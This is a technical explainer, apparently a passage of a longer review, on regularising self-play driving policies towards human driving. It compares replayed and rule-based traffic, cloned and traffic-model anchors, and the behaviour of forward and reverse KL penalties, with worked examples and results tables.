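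### Who is at fault

Replayed cars can drive into the tested car from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues also count at-fault collisions, using a rule from the NAVSIM driving benchmark. A collision counts as the tested car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and the tested car was moving towards that vehicle.

Counting only at-fault collisions can change which policy looks safer. A policy regularised with only ten minutes of human driving collided in 3.9% of the replay tests, compared with 2.7% for the unregularised policy, but its at-fault rate was lower, at 1.4% compared with 2.1%. Regularised cars drive more slowly, so replayed cars probably run into them more often. Leaving out those collisions is reasonable if a real driver would have braked in time.

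The rule assigns blame crudely, however. If a car pulls out across traffic and is hit in the side, it may not count as at fault, because the other car was not in front of it. A car that stops for no reason and is hit from behind also escapes blame. Conversely, Cornelisse and colleagues describe replayed cars that cut in so sharply that the tested car had almost no chance of avoiding them, yet the tested car could still be counted at fault. The total collision rate and the at-fault rate are more informative together than either is alone.

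### Recorded and rule-based traffic as stand-ins for people

Replayed drivers never deviate from their recorded path, which makes them seem far more aggressive than real drivers, as Montali and colleagues point out. They can also seem too polite, because if a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car go first, the replayed car will slow down no matter what the tested car does.

A car in replayed traffic is safest where the original car was, so a low collision rate in log replay partly measures closeness to the recorded path. The collision rate and the closeness measure are therefore not independent evidence that a policy interacts well with people. A policy can also learn to suit replayed traffic specifically. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed traffic, and these had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in replay tests but 0.8% to 1.2%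 when driving among copies of themselves.

Rule-based traffic does react. In the Intelligent Driver Model, each car sets its acceleration by the formula

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is its speed, v₀ the speed it wants, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it wants. The constant a is its maximum acceleration, and δ controls how acceleration tails off near the desired speed. If the gap shrinks to half of what the car wants, the last term becomes 4 and the car brakes at a rate of at least 3a. A tested car that slows down unexpectedly will therefore usually not get hit from behind, as it might in log replay.

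But these cars keep to their lanes and respond mainly to whatever is directly ahead, so they never negotiate over who goes first. Montali and colleagues call them overly accommodating. Distelzweig and colleagues show how easy such traffic can be to drive in. On nuPlan, a planner that cannot change lanes scored 92 by following its lane at one of 15 candidate speeds and checking for collisions.

Even this simple traffic can reveal that a policy depends on its training partners. Distelzweig and colleagues trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. The policy with the simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its rate was about ten times higher among rule-based cars and did not steadily improve with more training. Replayed traffic produced the most at-fault collisions of the kinds they tried.

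Reactive traffic also gives a more cautious picture of what regularisation achieves. In 200 especially interactive scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues measured these at-fault collision rates:

| Human driving used | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Regularisation with half an hour of data cuts the rate by 2.3 percentage points in replayed traffic but only 1.0 in rule-based traffic. With three hours of data, the improvement in rule-based traffic is too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the benefit in replayed traffic may therefore come from staying near the recorded path, where replayed cars are less likely to hit the tested car. The improvement with 30 hours of data is more convincing because it is clear in both kinds of traffic.

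Learned traffic models could behave realistically and also react to the planner being tested, but they are hard to validate. *SPACeR* scored a range of planners in replayed traffic, among fine-tuned SMART cars and among its own agents. Scores among its own agents correlated least with the replay scores, which the paper takes as a sign that its agents react more. That is plausible, but agents that reacted unrealistically could also lower the correlation. Settling the question would require knowing how the same planners perform among human drivers.

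### People as judges and as other drivers

The closest these experiments come to human judgement is the researchers watching simulated drives themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues report that their regularised cars keep larger following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. This observation is useful because the realism score has trouble detecting these habits, but it comes from the people who built the cars. Independent viewers who did not know which policy they were watching would provide stronger evidence.

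Viewers can judge whether driving looks human, but they don't have to react to it. A more demanding test would have people drive other cars in the simulator and record how often they brake hard, hesitate or misjudge what the tested car will do. This would directly test whether human drivers can anticipate the policy. Replayed and rule-based cars can't test this because they don't form expectations about other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues used only these two substitutes for human drivers, and they leave open how far their results apply to real roads.

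## Building the reference model of human driving

A divergence penalty compares the new policy with a model of human driving, called the reference policy or anchor. Developers train this model first, then freeze it while the new policy learns. Cornelisse and colleagues use a small cloned policy, while *SPACeR* uses a much larger traffic model.

### From recorded positions to actions

The first step is to infer the driver's actions from the car's recorded positions (x, y) and headings ψ. Cornelisse and colleagues define an action as the car's movement over one time step: Δx metres forwards, Δy metres sideways and a turn of Δψ. They recover it by running the simulator's movement rule backwards:

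Δx = cos ψₜ (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + sin ψₜ (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)

Δy = −sin ψₜ (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + cos ψₜ (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)

Δψ = ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ

If a car with a heading of 30 degrees moves 0.87 metres along the x axis and 0.50 metres along the y axis, then Δx is 1.0 and Δy is about 0. The car drove one metre straight ahead, at 10 metres a second.

The researchers then rounded each of the three numbers to the nearest of a fixed set of values, called bins. Forward movement, for example, ranges from −3.5 to 3.5 metres per step. The paper gives different numbers of bins in different places, from 51 to 512. To measure the rounding error, the researchers replayed the inferred actions in the simulator with 512 bins for each number. The cars ended up an average of 9.7 centimetres from their recorded positions, compared with 0.1 centimetres without rounding. Nearly all the error was sideways, probably because a tiny error in heading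 takes a car further off line the further it drives. Rounding also raised the share of cars leaving the road from 0.8% to 1.2%, and the share colliding from zero to 0.4%.

This is a big improvement on the 2024 experiments. Cornelisse and Vinitsky inferred acceleration and steering with a bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel, and rounded the results to their grid of 651 actions. When they replayed those actions, only 78% of the recording cars reached their destinations and 9.2% left the road. Without rounding, 86% arrived and 5.1% left the road. So some of the bad driving in the 2024 reference model was already in its training data.

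### Why only the recording car

Both projects clone only the recording car, whose track is the cleanest. Inferring actions from the other tracks turns small position errors into jerky movements. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested how much this matters by cloning one policy from recording cars and another from randomly chosen vehicles. When controlling the recording car, the policy cloned from recording cars reached its destination in 73% of scenes, and the other policy did so in 48%. When they controlled randomly chosen vehicles, the rates were 51% and 46%.

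Cornelisse and colleagues add that nobody can verify how well the surrounding drivers drove. But leaving them out means the reference model learns from only a narrow group of drivers and has no examples of people walking or cycling. Each scene also contributes only one track of about nine seconds, so half an hour of driving takes 200 scenes.

### Fitting and freezing the anchor

Training a cloned policy also requires a record of what the driver could see. To obtain these observations, Cornelisse and colleagues move the car through the simulator along its recorded path and save what the simulated agent observes at each point. They place the car at each recorded position instead of driving it there with the inferred actions, so the rounding errors cannot build up. However, this method adds no examples of returning to the path after an error.

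They then train a network of about 776,000 parameters with the behavioural cloning loss, stop when its performance on held-out scenes no longer improves, and freeze it. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current observation alone. It also predicts Δx, Δy and Δψ separately and multiplies their probabilities, so it can't link speed to turning. If drivers in some situation either go straight on quickly or slow down and turn, the network also gives some probability to turning without slowing down.

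The researchers fitted four anchors in this way. Each anchor's score is the share of scenes in which it reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Exact matches | Within five bins | Loss | Score, replayed traffic | Score among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23% | 72% | 15.7 | 0.242 | 0.215 |
| 30 minutes | 36% | 87% | 5.3 | 0.371 | 0.277 |
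| 3 hours | 48% | 93% | 1.6 | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| 30 hours | 53% | 95% | 1.3 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

Even the best of these anchors fails in a third of the scenes, which is far too often for a car's planner. The "within five bins" column is also a lenient measure, because with 256 bins, five bins of forward movement amount to a speed difference of about 1.4 metres a second.

The ten-minute anchor's loss is barely better than that of a model that gives every action the same probability, which would be about 16.6 with 256 bins (3 × ln 256). Yet the anchor's preferred action is usually close to the driver's. Its loss is probably high because, when it is wrong, it is very confident and gives almost no probability to what the driver did.

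### Why a poor driver can be a useful anchor

The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with the 30-minute anchor scored 0.968 in replayed traffic, compared with 0.967 for an unregularised policy and 0.371 for the anchor itself. The reward is enough to teach the policy to reach its destination safely, so the anchor only has to steer it towards some of the many successful ways of driving.

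An anchor can help keep a policy close to human driving even if it can't complete a journey itself. A score of 0.371 over 90 time steps corresponds to a fatal mistake on about 1.1% of steps, if mistakes are spread evenly. This estimate is rough because real errors build on one another, but it shows how a model can choose sensible actions at nearly every step and still usually fail. The penalty compares the policy with the anchor at each step. If the anchor favours a slightly wrong steering angle, the policy can correct it at the next step, and the reward encourages this correction. By keeping the car on the road, the reward also keeps it in situations that resemble the recordings, where the anchor is most reliable.

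The reward can also correct the anchor's mistakes, but only partly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that their regularised agents left the road in 2–4% of cases, while replaying the human actions they had inferred for randomly chosen vehicles produced a rate above 12%. With stronger regularisation, however, their agents left the road more often, which the researchers attribute to the agents copying some of the anchor's mistakes. The same problem may explain a 2026 result in which 0.6% of unregularised cars left the road in replayed traffic, compared with 1.4% of those regularised with the 30-minute anchor and 1.1% with the 30-hour anchor.

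### Where the anchor misleads

The anchor is least reliable in situations that human drivers never got into. Self-play produces many of these, especially early in training, when the cars drive almost at random and end up sideways across lanes or facing oncoming traffic. The anchor still returns a set of probabilities in these situations, with no indication that they are unreliable.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this problem in simulated robots that walk or manipulate objects. Their reference policies give a bell curve over possible actions, with a mean μ and a spread σ. One would hope for a wide spread in unfamiliar situations. Instead, the researchers found that the spread shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations, because training rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrated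 situations. The penalty contains the term

(μ_policy − μ_reference)² / 2σ²_reference

so if the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the same disagreement costs 100 times as much. The policy is then under the most pressure to copy the reference exactly where the reference knows least. Setting a minimum spread prevents the penalty from exploding, but the policy still feels a pull towards a bad action. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a Gaussian process, a type of model whose spread grows with distance from the data.

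Driving anchors can be overconfident too. This result doesn't carry over to them exactly, because they use bins rather than bell curves and the penalty's direction also affects how it behaves. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured their anchor's entropy, which is zero for complete certainty and 6.48 if all 651 actions are equally likely. It averaged about 0.10 for recording cars in the training scenes and about 0.26 for cars or scenes outside the training data. An entropy of 0.26 is equivalent to choosing among 1.3 equally likely actions. The anchor became less certain in unfamiliar cases, but hardly enough to be a useful warning sign for the policy.

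*SPACeR* had a related problem when it used a cloned anchor of this kind as a baseline. Some of the anchor's probabilities were so close to zero that training became unstable, and the researchers had to set a floor of 10⁻²⁰. They didn't need a floor with their traffic model.

An anchor can also be too permissive. The theoretical paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an imitator that is properly uncertain about the person it imitates. Because the imitator can't rule out that the person would take some strange action, it gives that action some probability, and a policy can then take it without much penalty. The paper sums up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little probability unless it is confident that the person might take it. In an unfamiliar situation, however,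 this imitator may give almost no probability to any action and have to ask a human for help, which isn't practical in self-play with billions of simulated steps.

### Traffic models as anchors

*SPACeR* takes its traffic models from work on traffic prediction. In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) adapted the method behind large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They cut recorded tracks into half-second pieces and grouped similar ones into a fixed vocabulary of short movements. They did the same with pieces of road up to five metres long. The model predicts each road user's next movement token from that user's earlier tokens, the nearby map and the surrounding road users.

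SMART is trained with the same loss as behavioural cloning, so it shares the weakness of training only on recorded situations. Its advantages over the small anchors are memory, far more data and a network designed to relate road users to one another. Making it bigger barely improves realism. The version with 101 million parameters scored 0.761 in the Waymo challenge, compared with 0.759 for one with 7 million.

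Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, tackled the compounding errors directly. Their method, CAT-K (closest among top-K), takes a trained SMART model and fine-tunes it on situations it gets itself into:

1. At each step, find the K movements that the model considers most likely. They used 32.
2. Choose the one that takes the car closest to its next recorded position, and move the car there.
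3. Label the situation with the movement from the whole vocabulary that would best bring the car back to the recording.
4. Train the model to predict these labels.

The second step matters because a recording can guide the simulated car only while the car is doing roughly what the driver did. If the driver turned left and the car has gone straight on, steering it back towards the recorded path would teach it movements that make no sense. When the researchers instead chose at random among the model's five most likely movements, the realism score fell from 0.758 to 0.648. With CAT-K, the 7-million-parameter model reached 0.770, higher than the model 14 times its size. A carefully tuned version without CAT-K scored 0.767, so part of the gain came from better tuning.

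CAT-K seems to need a good starting model. When Cornelisse and colleagues applied it to SMART models they had trained on half an hour of driving, the at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic rose from 12.5% to 18.3%. With 30 hours of data, it rose only from 3.3% to 4.0%. A model trained on little data may not include the driver's real choice among its 32 most likely movements, and then the car drifts away from the recording even with CAT-K.

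### A teacher that sees more than its student

*SPACeR* uses a CAT-K model with 3.2 million parameters, trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes, to guide a policy with 65,000 parameters. The policy receives information about what is within 50 metres of its car at the current moment, while the reference model receives the whole scene and everyone's past movements. Researchers call this extra information privileged information, and often use it in robotics to train a simple "student" from a better-informed "teacher" that is needed only during training.

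A reference with privileged information may prefer an action because of something the policy can't observe. Suppose two situations look identical to the policy, but in one of them another car has just begun to brake. The reference might give waiting a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. The policy can do no better than 0.5 in both, and it is penalised each time. The reference can also be missing information. Unlike the small cloned anchors, SMART is not given the car's destination, so it may favour going straight on when the policy needs to turn.

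Comparing the policy with the reference requires both to assign probabilities to the same set of actions. *SPACeR* gives both a vocabulary of 200 short movements, and each selects a movement five times a second, rather than SMART's usual two. If the policy used steering and acceleration instead, the researchers would have to convert its every movement to the nearest one in the vocabulary during training. With a shared vocabulary, they can calculate the divergence exactly by summing 200 terms.

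The reference also needs much less computation than it would if it were driving. SMART generates traffic one movement at a time, updating the scene after each. In *SPACeR*, the small policy does the driving and the reference only evaluates the finished sequence, so it can calculate its probabilities for every car and time step in a single forward pass (one run through the network). It still uses so much memory that the researchers had to halve the number of simulated worlds they ran in parallel, which made training about half as fast.

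### How good the anchor has to be

Cornelisse and Vinitsky expected in 2024 that better cloned policies would improve their agents significantly. Later tests give that expectation only limited support.

*SPACeR* trained SMART references with 0.3, 1 and 3 million parameters, each with and without CAT-K fine-tuning. The weakest reference had a realism score of 0.636, but the policy anchored to it reached 0.732. Changing the vocabulary to 100 or 400 tokens also affected the reference's realism, but the resulting policies all scored around 0.73. The paper concludes that the reference works as a soft prior, giving the policy a general tendency towards human driving rather than behaviour to copy exactly.

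That is a reasonable conclusion, but the scores differ little. The unregularised policy in the same paper scored 0.710 and the best anchored one 0.741, so the weakest reference provided about 70% of a gain of only 0.031. Collisions and leaving the road count heavily towards realism, and a policy can learn to avoid both from the task reward without any reference. A small reference might score 0.636 mainly because it crashes, while still modelling human speed and following distance well. Comparing only the speed and acceleration scores would better test how much worse it is at guiding the policy.

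The type of anchor may matter more than its size. *SPACeR* also trained a policy with a simple cloned anchor fitted to the full Waymo training set, and it scored only 0.716. But the researchers had to use a much weaker penalty with that anchor, because a stronger one destabilised training. With the traffic model, they could use a weight 100 times as large, so it is unclear how much of the difference in score comes from better guidance and how much from the stronger penalty.

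Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They reached a realism score of 0.725 with half an hour of driving, and using up to 30 hours did not raise it. They suggest that the anchor's quality limits the score. That is hard to reconcile with the anchor's own score in replayed traffic, which rose from 0.371 to 0.666 over the same range. The limit may instead come from something all the anchors share, such as their lack of memory, or from the fixed regularisation weight. Training a better-designed anchor on the same half hour would help distinguish these explanations.

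More data does help in other ways. The policy with the ten-minute anchor scored 0.941 in replayed traffic, below the 0.967 of the unregularised policy, so a bad enough anchor can make driving worse overall. In the 200 especially interactive scenes, the 30-hour anchor gave the lowest at-fault collision rates in both replayed and rule-based traffic. Realism scores averaged over mostly easy scenes could well fail to show this difference.

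All of these tests compare better and worse models of roughly the same drivers. Their results suggest that an imprecise anchor can still be useful, because the reward corrects many of its mistakes. They don't show that a consistently wrong anchor would be useful too. If the anchor came from drivers who keep unusually long gaps, or who give way where local drivers don't, the policy could learn those habits without losing any reward.

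## The divergence penalty: formula, direction and weight

With the anchor frozen, developers add a penalty to the training objective so that the policy is trained to balance reward against divergence from the anchor. They choose where to measure the divergence, in which direction to calculate it and how heavily to weight it, and each choice affects how the car drives.

### Three objectives

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 2024 method is Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO). Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 method is spiced self-play, named for the small amount of human data it uses. Both penalise forward KL, or KL(reference, policy). *SPACeR* penalises reverse KL, or KL(policy, reference), and also adds a term to the reward.

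The signs differ between papers, partly because some use a loss to minimise and others an objective to maximise. All the versions below are objectives to maximise. J_PPO is the ordinary PPO objective, π is the policy and ref is the reference.

HR-PPO: J = (1 − λ) J_PPO − λ KL(ref, π)

Spiced self-play: J = J_PPO − λ KL(ref, π)

SPACeR: J = J_PPO [with reward r + α ln ref(a)] − β KL(π, ref)

The HR-PPO paper's text and results make clear that the divergence is a penalty, but the formula has a plus sign in front of it. Because the paper's appendix defines the PPO part as something to maximise, the formula read literally would reward the policy for diverging.

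Mixing the two parts, as HR-PPO does, is nearly the same as adding a penalty. Dividing the whole objective by 1 − λ doesn't change which policy is best, so an HR-PPO weight of 0.06 is equivalent to an added penalty with a weight of 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. The two weights differ much only when they are large. An HR-PPO weight of 0.5 is equivalent to an added weight of 1, and at an HR-PPO weight of 1 the reward disappears and the policy copies the anchor.

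The extra reward in *SPACeR*, α ln ref(a), is zero when the action's reference probability is 1 and becomes more negative as that probability falls. With α at 1, it would be −0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and −4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

### Measuring divergence where the policy drives

All three methods calculate the divergence at observations from the policy's own driving. After each batch of simulated driving, the training program gives the observations to both the policy and the anchor and compares their probabilities.

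A penalty calculated only at recorded observations would leave the policy unconstrained everywhere else. A car that drives 50% faster than people do soon reaches situations that no recording contains. It could match human choices perfectly in the recorded situations and still drive strangely in the new ones. With the anchor, the penalty can cover those situations too. Concurrent imitation applies an imitation loss to recorded situations, so it lacks this coverage, but it doesn't rely on a model's predictions.

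Forward KL turns out to be a kind of behavioural cloning. Expanding the formula gives

KL(ref, π) = − Σ ref(a) ln π(a) − H(ref)

where H(ref) is the reference's entropy. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so training can reduce only the other term, which is the cloning loss with the anchor's probabilities in place of a recorded driver's action. The policy is therefore cloning the anchor in situations of its own making. Ross and colleagues proposed something similar in 2010 as a remedy for compounding errors, with a real expert choosing the actions.

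The penalty applies to each decision separately. If a car accelerates too hard and reaches a junction at twice the normal speed, the penalty there pulls the policy towards whatever the anchor would do at that speed, which is probably to brake. The earlier decision to accelerate was penalised at the time, but not for leading to a situation where human-like driving is difficult. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also give a more general formula that subtracts the divergence from the reward at every step, which would give the policy an incentive to avoid situations in which it will later have to diverge. The loss they actually train with gives no such incentive, and neither does the one in spiced self-play. The likelihood term in *SPACeR* does, because PPO treats that term like any other reward and takes its future values into account.

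### The best policy for a single decision

The difference between the two directions is easiest to see in one isolated decision, where action a earns a reward r(a) and nothing happens afterwards. With reverse KL, the policy should maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / ref(a)]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. At the best policy, no such shift brings a gain. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore be the same for every action. Calling that shared value μ gives

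r(a) − β ln [π(a) / ref(a)] − β = μ

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant Z, gives

π(a) = ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

With forward KL, the policy should maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ ref(a) ln [ref(a) / π(a)]

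Setting the derivatives equal again gives r(a) + λ ref(a)/π(a) = μ, and so

π(a) = λ ref(a) / (μ − r(a))

Here μ is the value, slightly above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It usually has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by trial and error.

A car coming up behind a slow vehicle can brake, keep going or swerve around it. The reference policy rarely swerves, but swerving earns the most reward. Both penalties in the table have a weight of 0.25.

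| | Brake | Keep going | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, reverse KL | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Best policy, forward KL | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

For reverse KL, the exponential factors are 1, 2.23 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.868 and 0.546, and dividing by their sum of 2.014 gives the row in the table. For forward KL, μ is about 1.0034, so the probability of swerving is 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.0034, or about 0.73.

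Without a penalty, the car would always swerve. With a reverse KL penalty, it swerves about one time in four, and with a forward KL penalty, about three times in four.

### What each direction rules out

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own choices, so it penalises the policy for doing things the reference rarely does. If the reference gave swerving a probability of zero, any swerving would make the penalty infinite, so the policy could never swerve, however large the reward.

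Forward KL averages over the reference's choices and penalises the policy for failing to do what people do. The policy can never drop an action that the reference sometimes takes, because that would also make the penalty infinite. But forward KL places almost no limit on actions the reference never takes. If the reference's 1% chance of swerving is moved to braking, the forward-KL policy stays at about 0.15, 0.12 and 0.73, while the reverse-KL policy becomes 0.41, 0.59 and 0.

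Forward KL therefore does not reliably stop a car from doing things no person would do. It limits them only indirectly, by making the policy keep some probability on the actions people take. Reverse KL is the more natural choice for preventing dangerous new behavior, provided the reference's small probabilities reflect how rarely people behave that way.

Sometimes, though, the developer wants new behaviour. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) present NOMAD, which adapts a policy cloned in one city to another by self-play on the new city's map. In their main experiment, the reference comes from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and the policy has to drive in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. They chose forward KL because it penalises the policy for taking probability away from actions that are likely under the reference.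 They think this retains human-like driving while allowing the policy to change where the new city requires it. Reverse KL would penalise most heavily the moves that are correct in Singapore but very unlikely under the Boston reference.

Forward KL has the opposite weakness when the reference makes mistakes. Suppose the reference gives a 5% probability to steering off the road, which has a reward of −1, and 95% to a safe action with a reward of 0. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the best policy gives the bad action a probability of about 1% under forward KL and 0.1% under reverse KL. Over ten such decisions, a car that samples its actions would have roughly a 10% chance of leaving the road under forward KL and a 1% chance under reverse KL. This may partly explain why cars trained with forward KL sometimes leave the road more often than unregularised ones. A car that always takes its most probable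 action would avoid the mistake under either penalty.

The direction also matters when the reference has information that the policy lacks, as the traffic model in *SPACeR* does. Suppose two situations are equally common and look identical to the policy. The reference would pull out half the time in one, and one time in a thousand in the other, where it detects an approaching car. Ignoring the reward, the policy that minimises average forward KL pulls out about 25% of the time, the average of the two probabilities. The policy that minimises average reverse KL pulls out only about 3% of the time, which is their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. Reverse KL therefore makes the policy cautious when an action would be unwise in either situation, but it can also nearly eliminate a useful action because the reference avoids it in just one of them.

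### Equal weights are not equal strengths

The relative strength of forward and reverse KL depends on whether the reward favours adding an action that people rarely take or dropping one that they do take. In the swerving example, reverse KL brings the probability of swerving down to 0.27 with a weight of 0.25, while forward KL needs a weight of about 0.69. In the off-road example, forward KL holds the policy closer to the reference than reverse KL does at the same weight.

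The two directions produce nearly the same policy only when the policy stays very close to the reference. At a weight of 10, both give the car a probability of about 0.595 for braking, 0.394 for keeping going and 0.011 for swerving. Because the policies otherwise differ, a developer who switches direction needs to search for a new weight.

The weight also depends on the scale of the reward. PPO balances the penalty against estimated advantages, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky, Wang and colleagues and *SPACeR* all normalise by rescaling each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore barely change the balance between reward and divergence. Normalisation also makes the effect of a fixed weight change during training. When the policy has learned to avoid most crashes and returns differ less, normalisation enlarges the remaining differences, so the penalty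 becomes weaker in terms of the original reward.

The formula for forward KL gives a rough idea of the effect of NOMAD's weight of 0.08 on this scale. Suppose the reference waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. The best policy then goes 93% of the time if going is better by one standard deviation, and 20% of the time if it is better by a twentieth of a standard deviation.

The penalty therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker. It favours the human action where the available actions earn nearly the same reward, and has little effect where one action is clearly better. A weight of this size won't prevent cutting in if the time saved raises the return noticeably.

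### Why likelihood alone makes driving less varied

Instead of calculating a divergence, a developer could simply reward the car for taking actions the reference considers likely. Splitting reverse KL into two parts shows what is missing from that approach:

−KL(π, ref) = Σ π(a) ln ref(a) + H(π)

The sum is the average log-likelihood of the policy's actions under the reference, which the extra reward in *SPACeR* increases. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The reverse-KL penalty therefore rewards both log-likelihood under the reference and entropy, with equal weight.

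Without the entropy bonus, the best policy for a single decision puts all its probability on one action. In the swerving example, a likelihood weight of 0.25 gives total scores of −0.13 for braking, −0.04 for keeping going and −0.15 for swerving. The best policy therefore always keeps going, although the reference brakes more than half the time. Reverse KL with the same weight gives all three actions some probability. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus of its own, but in *SPACeR* its weight is only 0.0001, probably far too small to keep the policy from collapsing onto one action.

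*SPACeR* tested the two terms separately. With only the likelihood reward, the log-likelihood of the policy's actions rose during training, but the policy's entropy fell. The log-likelihood also rose with the KL penalty, and entropy stayed higher. The table gives the Waymo realism score and minADE, the error of the closest of several simulated runs.

| Training signal | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
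| Full task reward | 0.70 | 14.43 m |
| Goal + likelihood | 0.69 | 21.05 m |
| Goal + KL | 0.73 | 4.08 m |
| Collision and off-road penalties + KL | 0.74 | 4.73 m |
| Collision and off-road penalties + KL + likelihood | 0.74 | 4.68 m |

The fairest comparison is between goal plus likelihood and goal plus KL, because they differ only in the human-likeness term. The full task reward also penalises collisions and leaving the road, so its narrow lead over goal plus likelihood isn't evidence that the likelihood reward did harm.

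The realism score is sensitive to this loss of variety because it compares a recorded outcome with 32 simulated ones. If all 32 are the same, the recorded outcome often falls outside their range. *SPACeR* found that the likelihood reward slightly improved realism when the car always took its most probable action, but reduced it when the car sampled from its five most probable actions. The KL penalty improved realism in both cases.

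Variety matters less for a car's own planner, which makes one choice at a time and doesn't need to represent the whole range of human drivers. But the large difference in minADE suggests that the KL penalty did more than preserve variety. With an error of 21 metres, even the closest run was far from what the driver did. This may be partly because a log-likelihood is never positive, so each extra step adds a penalty. If reaching the goal ends the car's episode, the likelihood reward adds to the incentive to get there quickly. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

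Adding the likelihood reward on top of the KL penalty made no difference to the realism score. For a single decision, the combination gives

π(a) ∝ ref(a)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(a)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The likelihood term sharpens the reference, so that common actions become more common and rare ones rarer. If α and β were equal, it would square the reference probabilities, and the 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in the example would become about 0.70, 0.30 and 0.0002. A developer might want this if the rare actions are mostly the reference's mistakes, but it distorts the range of human behaviour that the KL penalty is supposed to preserve.

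### Choosing the weight

The projects that penalise forward KL from a cloned reference have settled on similar weights.

| Method | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| HR-PPO | Forward | 0.06 |
| Spiced self-play | Forward | 0.075 |
| NOMAD | Forward | 0.08 |
| SPACeR, traffic-model anchor | Reverse | Up to 1.0 |
| SPACeR's baseline with a cloned anchor | Reverse, later forward | 0.01 |

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.2 and got the best overall results with 0.06. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the weight at 0.075 throughout training. Wang and colleagues used 0.08 for every pair of cities, after finding that higher weights made the driving more realistic but reduced the share of cars that reached their goals. These projects are closely related, and the best weight depends on other choices, such as the number of actions and the quality of the anchor, so their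 agreement doesn't make 0.06 to 0.08 a general rule.

The cloned-anchor baseline in *SPACeR* is the exception, because weights above 0.01 destabilised its training. The direction of the penalty is a likely cause. The first submission of the paper used reverse KL for this baseline. The final version uses forward KL and reports whichever variant performed better, but it doesn't state which variant was unstable.

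Reverse KL is much more sensitive to tiny reference probabilities. A policy network produces a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores. The penalties push on the score for action a with these strengths, before multiplying by the weight:

Forward KL: ref(a) − π(a)

Reverse KL: π(a) { KL(π, ref) − ln [π(a)/ref(a)] }

The forward push is a difference between two probabilities, so its size can never exceed 1. The reverse push contains the logarithm of the reference probability, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the policy assigns equal probability to two actions and the reference assigns one of them only 10⁻²⁰, forward KL pushes that action's score down with a strength of 0.5, while reverse KL pushes it down with a strength of about 11.5.

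*SPACeR* set a floor of 10⁻²⁰ on the reference probabilities when it ran HR-PPO with the original steering and acceleration actions. The floor keeps ln ref(a) from falling below about −46. This prevents infinite values but still allows a very strong push, and the floor applies equally whether people never take an action or the cloned network is merely overconfident. Mixing a little uniform probability into the reference would be gentler, but it would also reduce the penalty for reckless actions.

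The traffic model's probabilities are probably less extreme, which would explain why it needed no floor, and its 200 short movements may also help. KL treats actions as unrelated labels, however similar they are. If a cloned anchor puts nearly all its probability on one steering value, it can give the next value an extremely low probability, even if the two would look the same on the road. With a finer grid of actions, an overconfident anchor can penalize the policy for more differences that don't matter. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how the anchor's entropy affects the result.

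### Where the method comes from

Driving researchers took the idea of penalising divergence from human behaviour from work on games. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, earlier systems, including the StarCraft program AlphaStar, used such penalties mainly to learn faster and explore better. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead used them to make an agent play more like a person. They gave driving as one of their motivating examples, arguing that a self-driving car at a four-way stop should follow human conventions rather than a solution it had found through self-play.

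Jacob and colleagues began with chess and Go, where a program can search ahead before it moves. A common search method starts from a policy's move probabilities and gradually shifts towards moves that lead to better positions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this approximately maximises expected reward minus a forward-KL penalty for diverging from the starting policy. Jacob and colleagues used a policy cloned from human games as the starting point and varied how strongly the search favoured that policy's moves.

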